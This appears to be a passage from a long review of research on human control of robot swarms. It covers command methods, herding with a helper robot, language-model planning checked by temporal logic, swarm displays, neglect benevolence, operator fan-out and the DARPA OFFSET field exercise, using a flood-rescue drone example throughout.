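| Map | People, selection | People, beacons | Random motion only | Random motion, stopping at objects | Spreading out and calling neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49 | 38 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Two rooms | 38 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Scattered obstacles | 36 | 31 | 34 | 40 | 60 |
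| Rooms and corridors | 35 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 40 |
| Both, with no map in advance | 37 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 61 |

Random motion represents an operator who gives no orders after the start. In open ground, such an operator would have beaten both groups of people. The evidence that people adapt well is that their share fell by only 28 per cent with selection between the open map and the one with rooms and corridors, while that of the program in the main comparison fell by 56 per cent. But people started from a lower level, and the program in the last column collected more than they did on every map. That program's share fell by 47 per cent between the same two maps, so people using selection adapted to rooms and corridors better than it did. On the two maps with scattered obstacles, however, they lost a larger part of their open-ground share than that program did.

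The comparison also put the participants at a disadvantage. The programs that looked for objects stopped robots at them automatically, and the researchers estimate that doing the same with beacons would have taken about 225 actions per mission. Participants gave 39 orders per mission with beacons and 56 with selection. Practice probably matters too. One of two experienced operators, both of whom had helped program the system, collected 72 per cent of the points on the open map using selection.

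Beacons probably did worse because they were less precise. A beacon order changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for a selection order, and people whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. The disadvantage grew with swarm size. According to the researchers' trend lines, going from 50 to 200 robots lowered scores by about 18 per cent with selection and 32 per cent with beacons. The programs' scores did not decline significantly, because robots in larger swarms had weaker sensors, so the swarms were about equally capable overall.

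Beacons could still be useful in the flood. If every drone should climb when it reaches a street with low cables, one beacon there is enough for the whole afternoon, whereas an operator using selection would have to select each drone as it arrived. Selection is better for sending one particular group to the school.

### Steering through a helper robot

These commands work only if the swarm, or at least a leader in it, can receive them, so they can't steer a flock of birds near an airport. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) tests a method based on herding, in which a shepherd commands a dog that the sheep avoid. In a virtual-reality game, 24 people used one helper robot to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed Reynolds's three rules and moved away from the helper when it came close.

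Each person tried two methods. With the first, they steered the helper continuously with a joystick. With the second, they pressed buttons for stored manoeuvres: circle left, circle right, drive or stop. For "drive", the software repeatedly calculated where the helper should go:

$$P = C - (R + d)\,\hat{u}$$

Here $C$ is the centre of the flock, $R$ the distance from the centre to the flock's furthest edge, $d$ an extra clearance, and $\hat{u}$ the direction from the flock to the pen. If the pen is 60 metres from the centre, $R$ is 12 metres and $d$ is 5 metres, the helper goes to a point 17 metres behind the centre, 77 metres from the pen. The person decides when to drive the flock, and the software keeps the helper out of it.

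In 90 seconds, people penned about 20 animals on average with the stored manoeuvres and about 10 with the joystick. They rated the workload at 9.7 on a 21-point scale with the manoeuvres and 11.9 with the joystick. Both methods worked better when the flock held together tightly. The manoeuvres' advantage did not differ significantly between tight and loose flocks, although the researchers had expected it to be greater with loose ones.

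Ten of the 24 people still preferred the joystick, and one said they liked having control of the helper at all times. Fourteen people suggested combining the two methods, and another wanted to adjust how closely the helper circled the flock. They had a practical reason to want more control, because loose flocks sometimes split. The software ignored groups of fewer than three animals when it calculated the flock's centre, but a larger splinter group could still shift the centre and change where the helper pushed from.

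A helper could also be useful with machines. Suppose a fault stops a dozen flood drones from accepting orders but leaves their separation rule intact. The operator could fly a healthy drone behind them to push them towards an open field. An attracting leader might fail here if the drones' cohesion rule no longer worked. An earlier study that Kolling and colleagues describe found that attracting leaders were more effective at moving a coherent flock and that repelling leaders could divide it, so the flood operator would have to watch for a split. The game's field was flat and empty, and the software always knew where every animal was, so the results are weak evidence for how well an operator could push drones down a street full of wires.

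### Orders in ordinary language

A library of manoeuvres covers only what its designers expected. A language model can turn a typed or spoken order into a plan, but may put the steps in the wrong order or include steps that no robot can perform. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combine a language model with rules in temporal logic. Their system works in four steps:

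1. It represents the mission's rules as logical formulas and works out which orders of tasks they permit.
2. The language model breaks each task into smaller steps, drawing on a library of stored plans and on what the robots can do.
3. An optimiser assigns the steps to robots.
4. The operator confirms or corrects the results, and software tracks whether the robots keep to the formulas.

A typical rule has the form

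$$\Box\,(s \rightarrow \Diamond\, p)$$

which means "whenever $s$ happens, $p$ must eventually follow". In the flood, $s$ might be "a drone has photographed people" and $p$ "a second drone has confirmed the picture".

In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant with 40 robots, the system completed 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative. When a search for a metal mesh to put out a gas fire failed after two minutes, the system switched to a plan that used water. The researchers also recruited 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional experience. For the other 15, the system cut planning time from 101 to 48 seconds. The paper's abstract reports a 49 per cent drop in physiological stress, but its results section links that figure to a workload questionnaire and gives a drop in stress of only about 11 per cent.

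A physical test involved eight robots and three operators in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks.

The logical check guarantees that a plan obeys the order and timing conditions in the formulas, but not that the robots can carry out the steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable actions and continuous, perfect communication, neither of which is realistic in a disaster. When they removed human verification, with the logic still in place, the plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4.

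The check also cannot show that a formula matches what the operator meant. Suppose the flood operator says, "Search the hospital before the school." One translation forbids any drone to search the school until the hospital is finished, so a plan that never reaches the school passes. Another requires both searches to happen "eventually", with no deadline, so a plan that reaches the school after dark also passes. Neither translation specifies whether "search" means one flight past the building or a picture of every window. The operator has to supply these details or notice that they are missing.

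Priorities that seem obvious in advance can also rule out a better plan. In the physical test, the rules put injured people first, then large fires, then small fires and a leaking tank. If the leak were spreading towards the injured people, sealing it first might be better, but the check would reject that plan. An interface could help by showing the operator a bad plan that the formula permits and a sensible one that it forbids. A plain-language warning such as "This order allows the swarm to skip the school" is easier to correct than a line of symbols.

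### Stored playbooks and composed commands

A playbook is a set of plans that people prepare before a mission so the operator can call them up by name. The helper robot's manoeuvres are a small playbook. Designers can test these plans and operators can rehearse them, and starting one during the mission takes one button press. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, breaking a task into steps took 18 seconds on average, including the exchange with the operator. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 180 metres in that time.

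A play can contain decisions that the operator doesn't know about. Suppose the flood swarm has a play called "street sweep", which photographs each street but skips any that a drone has photographed in the past hour. Its designer wrote it to map damage, for which a picture less than an hour old is good enough. An operator looking for people runs it at 15:00. The drones skip Mill Street because one of them photographed it at 14:10, although a family has climbed onto a roof there since.

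The operator intended to search the streets, but the play's designer decided to skip any photographed in the past hour. It is reasonable to say that the operator chose this rule too if they knew about it and could have changed it. Otherwise, they chose only what the play's name describes. Showing "skips streets photographed in the past 60 minutes" beside the button, with an editable number, would let the operator make that decision.

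If the operator composes the command during the mission, the designer's one-hour rule need not apply. The operator could say, "Look again for anyone who has climbed onto a roof since two o'clock." But this order does not specify the height, the camera angle or when a street counts as finished, so the language model has to fill them in. It may take them from a stored plan or generate them from patterns in its training data. If it generates them, nobody has chosen those values for this flood or tested them together.

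Composed plans may also depend heavily on stored ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the retrieval of stored plans and other background knowledge, the quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.4, slightly lower than the score without human verification. The intentions of whoever wrote the library therefore still shaped the operators' plans, but they were harder to see because the new plans did not name the stored ones they drew on.

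A rehearsed play is safer for an order the operator will need in a hurry, such as clearing the air around the helipad for a helicopter. A composed command makes more sense when no play fits and there is time to read the plan. The software should then mark every value the operator did not state, such as a search height of 60 metres, so that it does not look like part of the order.

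## Knowing the swarm's state and when to intervene

An operator who has chosen the right command must still decide when to send it. That depends on knowing where the vehicles are, what the swarm is doing and what it will do after the command. A map of the vehicles' positions shows only the first of these.

A single map image of 20 flood drones in a ring around the hospital doesn't show whether they are circling the building, closing in on it or moving away, but their movements narrow down the possibilities. Kolling and colleagues cite research in which small samples of robots' turning rates and numbers of neighbours were enough to distinguish a flock moving in one direction from one moving in a circle. That research covered one flocking rule and only two behaviours, so distinguishing 16 would probably be harder.

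Even an operator who knows that the drones are circling can't tell how they will respond to an order. An order to double the ring's width may work if neighbouring drones are close together, but if they are already near the limit of their radio range, it breaks the ring into pieces that no longer coordinate. The map looks much the same in both cases because it doesn't show the radio links.

### What each kind of display hides

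If each of the 60 drones sends one kilobyte five times a second, the operator's station has to receive 300 kilobytes a second, not counting any pictures. Two coordinates fit into 8 bytes, so positions need only 2.4 kilobytes a second, and the rest is battery charge, current task, sensor readings and so on. Shortening the messages may not be enough, because a channel that carries 20 short messages a second would still be 15 times too slow for the 300 that the drones send each second.

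The swarm can instead work out a summary and have one drone send it. The table assumes five updates a second, with 4 bytes for each number in a summary and 1 byte for the count of drones in each square.

| Display | Data per second | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone's full report | 300 kilobytes | No positions, but the operator has to find the pattern |
| Centre and average heading | 60 bytes | Shape, spread and splits |
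| Outline, drawn as an ellipse | 100 bytes | Empty space inside the outline |
| Density map of the 60 squares | 300 bytes | Headings, and which drone is where |
| Full reports from four leaders | 20 kilobytes | Followers that have lost their leader |

These figures cover only the link to the operator. The drones also have to exchange messages among themselves to calculate a centre or an outline.

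Suppose 54 drones are over the hospital and six have drifted 2 kilometres east. The centre of all 60 is only 200 metres east of the hospital, which looks like ordinary drift. If the six have also lost radio contact, the other 54 calculate the average without them and the centre doesn't move. An outline of all 60 would be more than 2 kilometres long, but a swarm that has spread out on purpose could have the same outline. A density map shows six drones in a distant square if its colours distinguish six from zero. The leader display looks normal unless one of the six is a leader. With full reports, the operator can see all six dots but has to notice them and work out whether anyone sent them there.

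A simple remedy is to show how many drones contributed to the summary. If only 54 of 60 did, the operator knows that six are missing, but not where they are.

### Experiments on swarm displays

People have done fairly well with summaries in experiments. Kolling and colleagues describe a foraging task in which people received either the location of a single robot at each update, the swarm's centre and average heading, or the location of every robot. They performed about equally well with the last two. This suggests that an operator who only has to guide a moving group doesn't need individual positions, as long as the group stays together.

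*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment in which people predicted a swarm's future state. The experiment compared four displays: every robot's position and heading, an ellipse around the swarm's centre, leaders at the swarm's edge, and leaders spread evenly through the swarm. People predicted spatial qualities most accurately with the first two. The ellipse was preferred for low bandwidth.

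Prediction also improves with practice. In another study that Kolling and colleagues review, people saw robots scattered among obstacles and chose whether to disperse or gather them to cover as much ground as possible. At first they chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the end of 50 trials, they chose correctly 80 per cent of the time.

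Roundtree and colleagues' own comparison had 56 participants, who each supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres of its base, move there, and then choose a second site. Half the participants saw every drone on a map, while the other half saw each group as a rectangle with four quadrants, one for each stage of the decision. A quadrant grew brighter as more drones reached that stage. Every participant used two decision rules. Under one, the drones built up support for a site themselves and the operator could influence them, while under the other, the operator had to build the support and make the final choice.

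During the task, participants answered three kinds of questions: perception (e.g., which groups were investigating a site), comprehension (e.g., which group had reached a majority), and projection (whether support for a site would fall). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Drones decide, every drone shown | Drones decide, abstract display | Operator decides, every drone shown | Operator decides, abstract display |
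|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59 | 92 | 80 | 94 |
| Comprehension | 72 | 88 | 65 | 91 |
| Projection | 65 | 90 | 52 | 77 |

The abstract display did better throughout, even on perception. When the operator had to build the support, accuracy on both displays was highest for perception, lower for comprehension and lowest for projection, which means predicting what would happen next.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The two displays were tested in separate evaluations at different universities, so participants were not randomly assigned to a display. The example questions were also about support for sites, which the abstract display was designed to show. Participants could not have used it to tell whether a drone had strayed. The effect on results was small. On a scale from 67 to 100, the average value of the chosen sites was about 92 with the abstract display and 90 with the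 map. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that no single combination of display and decision rule was the most transparent.

Displays can also use sound or touch. Kolling and colleagues mention a study with 16 participants in which combining these with visual signals about the swarm's speed, strength and dispersion shortened response times.

### Acting on an old picture

Signal delay makes every display out of date. If signals take 10 seconds each way and a flood drone flies at 10 metres a second, the drone is already 100 metres past the position on the screen. An order sent now will reach it after it has flown another 100 metres.

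Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested this delay with 21 people and 40 simulated ground robots in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). The operator sent the swarm a direction of travel, which each robot interpreted with some error. The robots then averaged their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds until the headings agreed. A second command made them keep a suitable distance from one another. The task was to find 40 targets, each of which counted only if at least six robots detected it at once.

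Each person worked without delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The software used each robot's last known heading and speed to draw where it would be when the effect of a new command could appear on the screen.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
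| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The predictive display recovered most of the lost targets, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The connectivity measure is zero when the swarm is split into separate groups and rises as its links become denser. This measure was higher with delay, apparently because people waited to see the effect of one command before giving another.

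Walker and colleagues take this as evidence that leaving a swarm alone can help it. Waiting did help the swarm stay together, but people found the most targets when they had no delay and gave the most commands. Kolling and colleagues go further, writing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. The condition with prediction is better evidence for waiting, because people gave about a third fewer commands than without delay and found nearly as many targets.

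### Neglect benevolence

With some swarms, an operator gets a better result by waiting before giving a command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this property in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. It contrasts with neglect tolerance, which measures how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far.

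*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defined the idea. Sycara, one of the co-authors, set out the definition in a 2016 talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. It assumes a swarm with known dynamics, a measure of performance, a command and a set of goal states. A state is neglect benevolent if applying the command immediately leads to worse performance than applying it after a wait. A swarm with at least one such state exhibits neglect benevolence.

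If the measure is the time until the swarm settles at its new goal, one can write it as

$$T(\tau) = \tau + S(x(\tau))$$

where $\tau$ is the moment at which the command takes effect, $x(\tau)$ is the state the swarm has reached by then, and $S$ is the time it needs to settle from that state. Waiting another second pays only if it shortens the settling time by more than a second. The best moment is the $\tau$ with the smallest $T$, and the swarm benefits from neglect if this is later than zero.

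A single flood drone can show the effect. Suppose it flies along a street towards a point 100 metres away, at a speed of a tenth of the remaining distance per second. It starts at 10 metres a second and slows as it gets closer. As it sets off, the operator decides it should stop at 60 metres instead. The table shows when it comes within a metre of the new goal and stays there.

| New order takes effect after (s) | Position at that moment (m) | Settled after (s) |
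|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 |
| 5 | 39 | 35 |
| 8 | 55 | 24 |
| 9 | 59 | 9 |
| 10 | 63 | 22 |
| 15 | 78 | 44 |

An immediate order makes the drone slow down early as it approaches 60 metres. The drone gets there faster under the old order because it is still heading for a point further on.

This gain depends on the speed rule. A drone that flew at a constant 10 metres a second and stopped instantly would reach 60 metres in six seconds under either order. The gain also depends on where the new goal is. If the goal were 40 metres behind the starting point, every second of waiting would make the drone arrive later.

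Nagavalli and colleagues proved in 2014 that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which means that such a system has some states in which waiting helps. The proof doesn't show that waiting usually helps. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear systems whose rules don't change over time. It includes consensus rules with fixed links and a suitable step size.

With many vehicles, the swarm rarely passes exactly through the new formation on its way to the one it was originally sent to, so the best moment for the new command has to be calculated. Nagavalli and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. In one of Sycara's examples, robots are changing formation in a room and the best time for the new command is after 20.6 seconds, so a command after 10 seconds is too early. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014) reports a successful demonstration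 with physical ground robots but gives no times.

Timing inside the swarm matters too. The abstract of a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis on neglect benevolence reports that an adversary can shift the value a whole swarm agrees on just by changing when some members make their consensus updates.

### How an early order splits a group

Sending a command too early can do more damage than arriving late. Suppose six flood-response drones have orders to gather at a bridge. Four have arrived, and the other two are 500 and 600 metres to the east. The drones can relay orders to each other over at most 250 metres, and the operator's only radio link is to one of the four at the bridge. The operator now wants all six to go to a school 800 metres west of the bridge. Every drone flies at 10 metres a second.

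| Operator sends the order | First four reach the school after | All six reach it after |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 80 s | Never |
| After 30 s | 110 s | 140 s |
| After 60 s | 140 s | 140 s |

If the operator sends the order at once, the four drones leave before the other two can receive it. When those two reach the bridge, the four are at least 500 metres further west and the two have no link to the operator.

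After 30 seconds, the nearer of the two drones is 200 metres from the bridge. It receives the order and passes it to the one behind it, and both fly straight on to the school. Waiting the full 60 seconds for all the drones to gather gains nothing, because the last drone has to fly 1,400 metres either way. The operator therefore needs to wait only until the group is connected, which may be well before it has finished gathering.

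Sycara shows a similar outcome in a simulation. Only four robots reach the goal when the new command takes effect immediately, because the swarm splits, but all of them reach it when the command is delayed. Kolling and colleagues add that frequent changes of direction can break up a flock if it doesn't regain cohesion between them, and that delays and sensing errors increase the risk.

### Whether people learn to wait

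Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can judge when to intervene. Participants watched a swarm move towards one formation and chose when to redirect it to another. With practice, they learned to approximate the best time. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, report that people still almost always acted too early.

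This bias is understandable, since waiting feels like doing nothing. It may also be the safer error when the swarm is not at risk of splitting. In the single-drone example, acting too early never takes longer than the 41 seconds an immediate order takes, while the loss from waiting too long has no limit. But in the six-drone example, acting too early leaves two drones behind.

According to Sycara, people recognise group behaviour by cues such as shared headings and speeds. Few of these cues are present while a swarm is changing formation, which is partly why its state is hard to judge. Nagavalli and colleagues found in 2015 that displays can help if they show the values the robots are agreeing on.

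Calculating the best moment exactly requires predicting the settling time for many possible moments. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how closely the swarm is following its intended direction, and how well it is holding together. For the flood, a light beside the send button could show this estimate, turning green once all the drones are connected and their headings agree. The operator could still press the button while the light was red.

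Operators may make little use of more elaborate help. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to guide ten simulated robots past obstacles by planning a sequence of behaviours and the duration of each. Eleven of them also had the option of entering only the durations and letting software choose the behaviours. They used this aid for about a quarter of their sequences. The groups with and without the aid both completed about three quarters of the maps, with no significant difference in path length or time. The software took up to 8 seconds to answer and sometimes led the robots into a dead end behind an obstacle.

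The aid also left the timing to people, which the earlier research had found they judge badly, while the software chose the behaviours. The Carnegie Mellon abstract describes a later algorithm that finds both the order and the duration of behaviours, but only for those based on consensus.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

Letting a swarm settle before giving a new order does not necessarily delay an urgent task such as rescuing a drowning person, because the calculation of the best time to intervene includes the wait. If an immediate order gets the swarm to its goal soonest, the calculated waiting time is zero. Sycara also reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. In the single-drone example, a drone that has to settle at 60 metres within 30 seconds can do so only if the new order takes effect between about 7 and 11 seconds after the start.

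This answer assumes that the operator knows the best moment and that the chosen measure reflects the emergency. Gusts of wind and lost messages make the first assumption doubtful. The second fails if one drone is enough, such as when a swimmer near the school needs a camera overhead. Four drones after 80 seconds are then better than six after 140. The operator doesn't have to abandon the other two, either. Three drones can leave the bridge at once and arrive after 80 seconds, while the one with the radio link stays behind to pass on the order. The last drone still arrives after 140 seconds.

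An order to clear the helipad for a helicopter shouldn't wait for a neat formation either, because the aim is to get the last drone out as soon as possible. The experiments on neglect benevolence measured targets, cohesion and time to a goal, but did not include harm that grows while the operator waits.

In some swarms, waiting also reduces the operator's influence. In Roundtree and colleagues' task, a group committed to a site once 60 of its 200 drones favoured it and moved there once 100 did. Each operator request to investigate another site made only 10 undecided drones favour that site, so an operator who waited until 90 drones favoured a poor site had very little time left before the group moved.

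*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) reports the same problem in a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The operator could place a beacon that attracted exploring robots. Few robots were still exploring as the swarm settled on a site, so a late beacon had hardly any effect. A stronger beacon, which also sent out some of the robots waiting at the base, stayed effective for longer.

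The stronger beacon also made the operator's mistakes more harmful. The display showed how many robots left and returned in each direction, but not where they were in between. In one simulation, traps that the operator didn't know about surrounded the best site. When the operator tried to attract robots there, the swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with the weaker beacon and at least 80 per cent with the stronger one.

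## How many vehicles one person can supervise

While one drone works alone, its operator can attend to another. Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active after an instruction and how long the operator spends interacting with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

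$$F = \frac{T_n}{T_i} + 1$$

Here $T_n$ is the neglect time, or how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and $T_i$ is the interaction time, or how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a flood drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can help four other drones in the meantime, so the fan-out is 5.

This assumes that the drones need help neatly in turn. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add an average waiting time, $T_w$:

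$$F = \frac{T_n}{T_i + T_w} + 1$$

With 10 seconds of waiting per interaction, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.4, which in practice means three drones. The correction is rather harsh because the operator is helping one drone while another waits, and the formula counts those seconds against both.

A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in a study of 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The sessions contained 7 or 13 events that required a new plan. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked on one, and 35 seconds in a queue. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four scheduling aids the operator had.

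The drop was smallest with the most automated aid, which carried out critical actions itself unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. It backfired, because people kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked aircraft already in trouble. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain. The finding about delays from not noticing problems is better supported, since these delays made up most of the waiting in both the easier and the harder sessions.

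Measured fan-outs can be very low. *Plan or not* (2014) reports 1.66 for a search-and-rescue task, rising to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. In the basic formula, fan-out is the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, so each robot occupied about 60 per cent of the person's time without planning and 43 per cent with it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search, but that some tasks in its own experiments showed no such plateau.

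### Group orders and exceptions

The formula applies to vehicles that each need their own share of the operator's attention. But an order to a whole swarm, such as "Search the eastern bank first", takes the operator perhaps ten seconds, whether 6 drones receive it or 600.

Exceptions scale less well. An exception is a problem that a vehicle cannot solve and has to hand to a person, such as a cable it can't find a way around. Each exception usually concerns one drone, so 60 drones produce ten times as many as six. If each flood drone needs 90 seconds of help every two hours, 60 drones take up 5,400 of the operator's 7,200 seconds, or 75 per cent, and 80 drones take up all of them. The basic fan-out formula gives the same limit, because each drone runs for 7,110 seconds between 90-second interactions, and 7,110 / 90 + 1 = 80.

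The practical limit is lower. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A 70 per cent limit would allow 56 drones. Group orders also use some of that 70 per cent. Twenty orders of 30 seconds each would take up 8 per cent of the two hours.

Drones also wait longer as the operator gets busier. The table assumes that exceptions arrive at random and that each takes exactly 90 seconds to resolve.

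| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 15 s |
| 40 | 50% | 45 s |
| 60 | 75% | 2 min 15 s |
| 72 | 90% | 6 min 45 s |

Increasing the swarm by a fifth, from 60 to 72 drones, triples the wait for the operator. A drone that can hover for 20 minutes would use a third of its battery while waiting.

With 60 drones, halving either the number of exceptions or the time each one takes cuts the operator's load to 37.5 per cent. But the average wait falls to 27 seconds if exceptions are half as frequent, and to about 14 seconds if each takes half as long. A better screen for diagnosing stuck drones may therefore shorten waits more than making the drones more reliable.

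*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to robots that learn to handle objects such as a test tube. The researchers measured how much help one robot needed on each of four tasks and multiplied by ten. By this estimate, one person supervising ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. They warn that these averages don't limit how many robots may call for help at once, and they suggest pausing any robot that is waiting. Pausing causes few problems for a robot on a workbench, but a drone keeps using its battery while it hovers.

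Exceptions tend to happen at the same time because they share causes. If a gust puts six flood drones in trouble at once, the last one waits seven and a half minutes for help, even if the operator has nothing else to do.

A larger swarm may also produce more exceptions per drone. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes earlier research in which adding robots at first increased what the group achieved but reduced each robot's contribution. Beyond a certain size, the group's total fell as well. Suppose that half of the flood drones' exceptions come from drones blocking one another, and that doubling the number of drones doubles the blockages each one meets. Doubling the swarm to 120 then triples the operator's work, from 75 to 225 per cent of the available time.

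### One hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. The programme began in 2017 and aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a town. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) announced the results of the last exercise, held in November 2021 in a training town at Fort Campbell. One of the two teams, led by the company Raytheon BBN, measured its operators' workload, the demand a task places on a person's mental and physical capacity.

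Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* According to Brown and Adams, the team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but arrived with 183: 44 wheeled robots and 139 small drones, none of which cost more than $3,900.

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a tabletop model, which the commander could turn and enlarge by hand. Before each run, the team prepared a plan of group tasks, and the commander released its parts one after another. The commander could also point at a building and ask for a search. Software called the dispatcher then chose the nearest free drones with suitable cameras, usually four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone planned its own route and flew home when its battery ran low.

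Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected data in 12 shifts, four of which took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because of rain.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned the readings into a workload estimate on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload, which amounts to about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because the divisor was the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

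Overload varied widely between shifts, and several had none. On 16 November, when official visitors were watching, the team wanted every working vehicle out at once. In the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to just under 5 per cent.

These percentages are rough. The researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used average values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual, and one commander ranked visual demands first among the causes of workload. The noise meter failed in every shift, so many of its readings are random draws around the average of the good ones. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, and the algorithm wrongly counted part of this as physical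 effort. Some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Who else was there and what went wrong

One person gave the swarm its orders, but many others kept it running. Adams and colleagues mention safety spotters in the field, crew members who changed batteries, someone at the dispatcher's computer, and a team leader who told the commander what to do next. The off-duty commander often helped lay out the vehicles. Simulated hazards also put vehicles out of play, and a "medic" had to walk through the launch area with a radio device to bring the drones back. The paper does not give the size of the crew.

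Developers were part of the support too. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on the other team's system, describes a change made during the exercise. Drones with low batteries had been landing wherever they found free space, so the team decided to send them to a common recovery point, which made the work on the ground easier. The developers wrote the new behaviour and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than 70 drones.

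Failures were frequent, though Adams and colleagues give no rate per vehicle or per hour. On 17 November, with gusts of 28 miles an hour, the mobile radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and each network restart required restarting all the vehicles. After the drones took off, those of one older model began to fall out of the sky, and the commander could not recall the rest until position reports resumed. In another shift, the commander sent five drones to deal with one object, but only one launched. Vehicles also blocked one another, especially just after a mass launch.

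The longest overload lasted just over four minutes. It came during the radio trouble on 17 November, before the main force had flown, when the commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles through a system that kept breaking down. This fits the exception arithmetic better than a vehicle count, because the work came from failures rather than the number of drones flying.

The commanders' own accounts support this, as both complained about having to pick vehicles one by one when they could not rely on the dispatcher. In one early shift, the dispatcher mixed real and simulated drones, so a commander had to select only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew in the launch area. The commander said "We were flying blind" of another period, when position reports were half a minute or more out of date.

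### How far the "yes" goes

The figure of 100 also depends on what one counts. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 physical vehicles ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. It later added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, which is a total over time, not the number moving at once. The simulated vehicles carried out their tasks automatically and could not be blocked, so they raised the total without adding many exceptions.

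Success is even harder to judge because Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions but report no score, such as the share of objects found or the time taken. The clearest stated goal, for the visitors' day, was to put every working vehicle in the launch area, send them all out immediately, and keep activity high for half an hour. Seventy-four out of 91 is impressive for cheap drones in a crowded car park, but it falls short of that goal.

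The wind, cold and 13-hour days made the exercise harder, but the objects that the vehicles had to find were easy to identify. They carried printed square codes that simple software could read, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a person. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, or live video, could increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, partly because the pictures were poor.

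The study had only two commanders, too few to tell how much overload depended on the person and how much on the circumstances. One commander accounted for 70 per cent of the overload estimates, but was also in charge on the visitors' day and during the radio failures of 17 November.

In the last shift, both commanders worked at once and divided the town between them. The commander with sensors showed no overload and said sharing had made the work easier. The other, whose workload nobody measured, found it harder because they had to talk more and it was not always clear which of them had caused an event near the boundary. Adding a second operator does not simply double the number of vehicles a team can handle.

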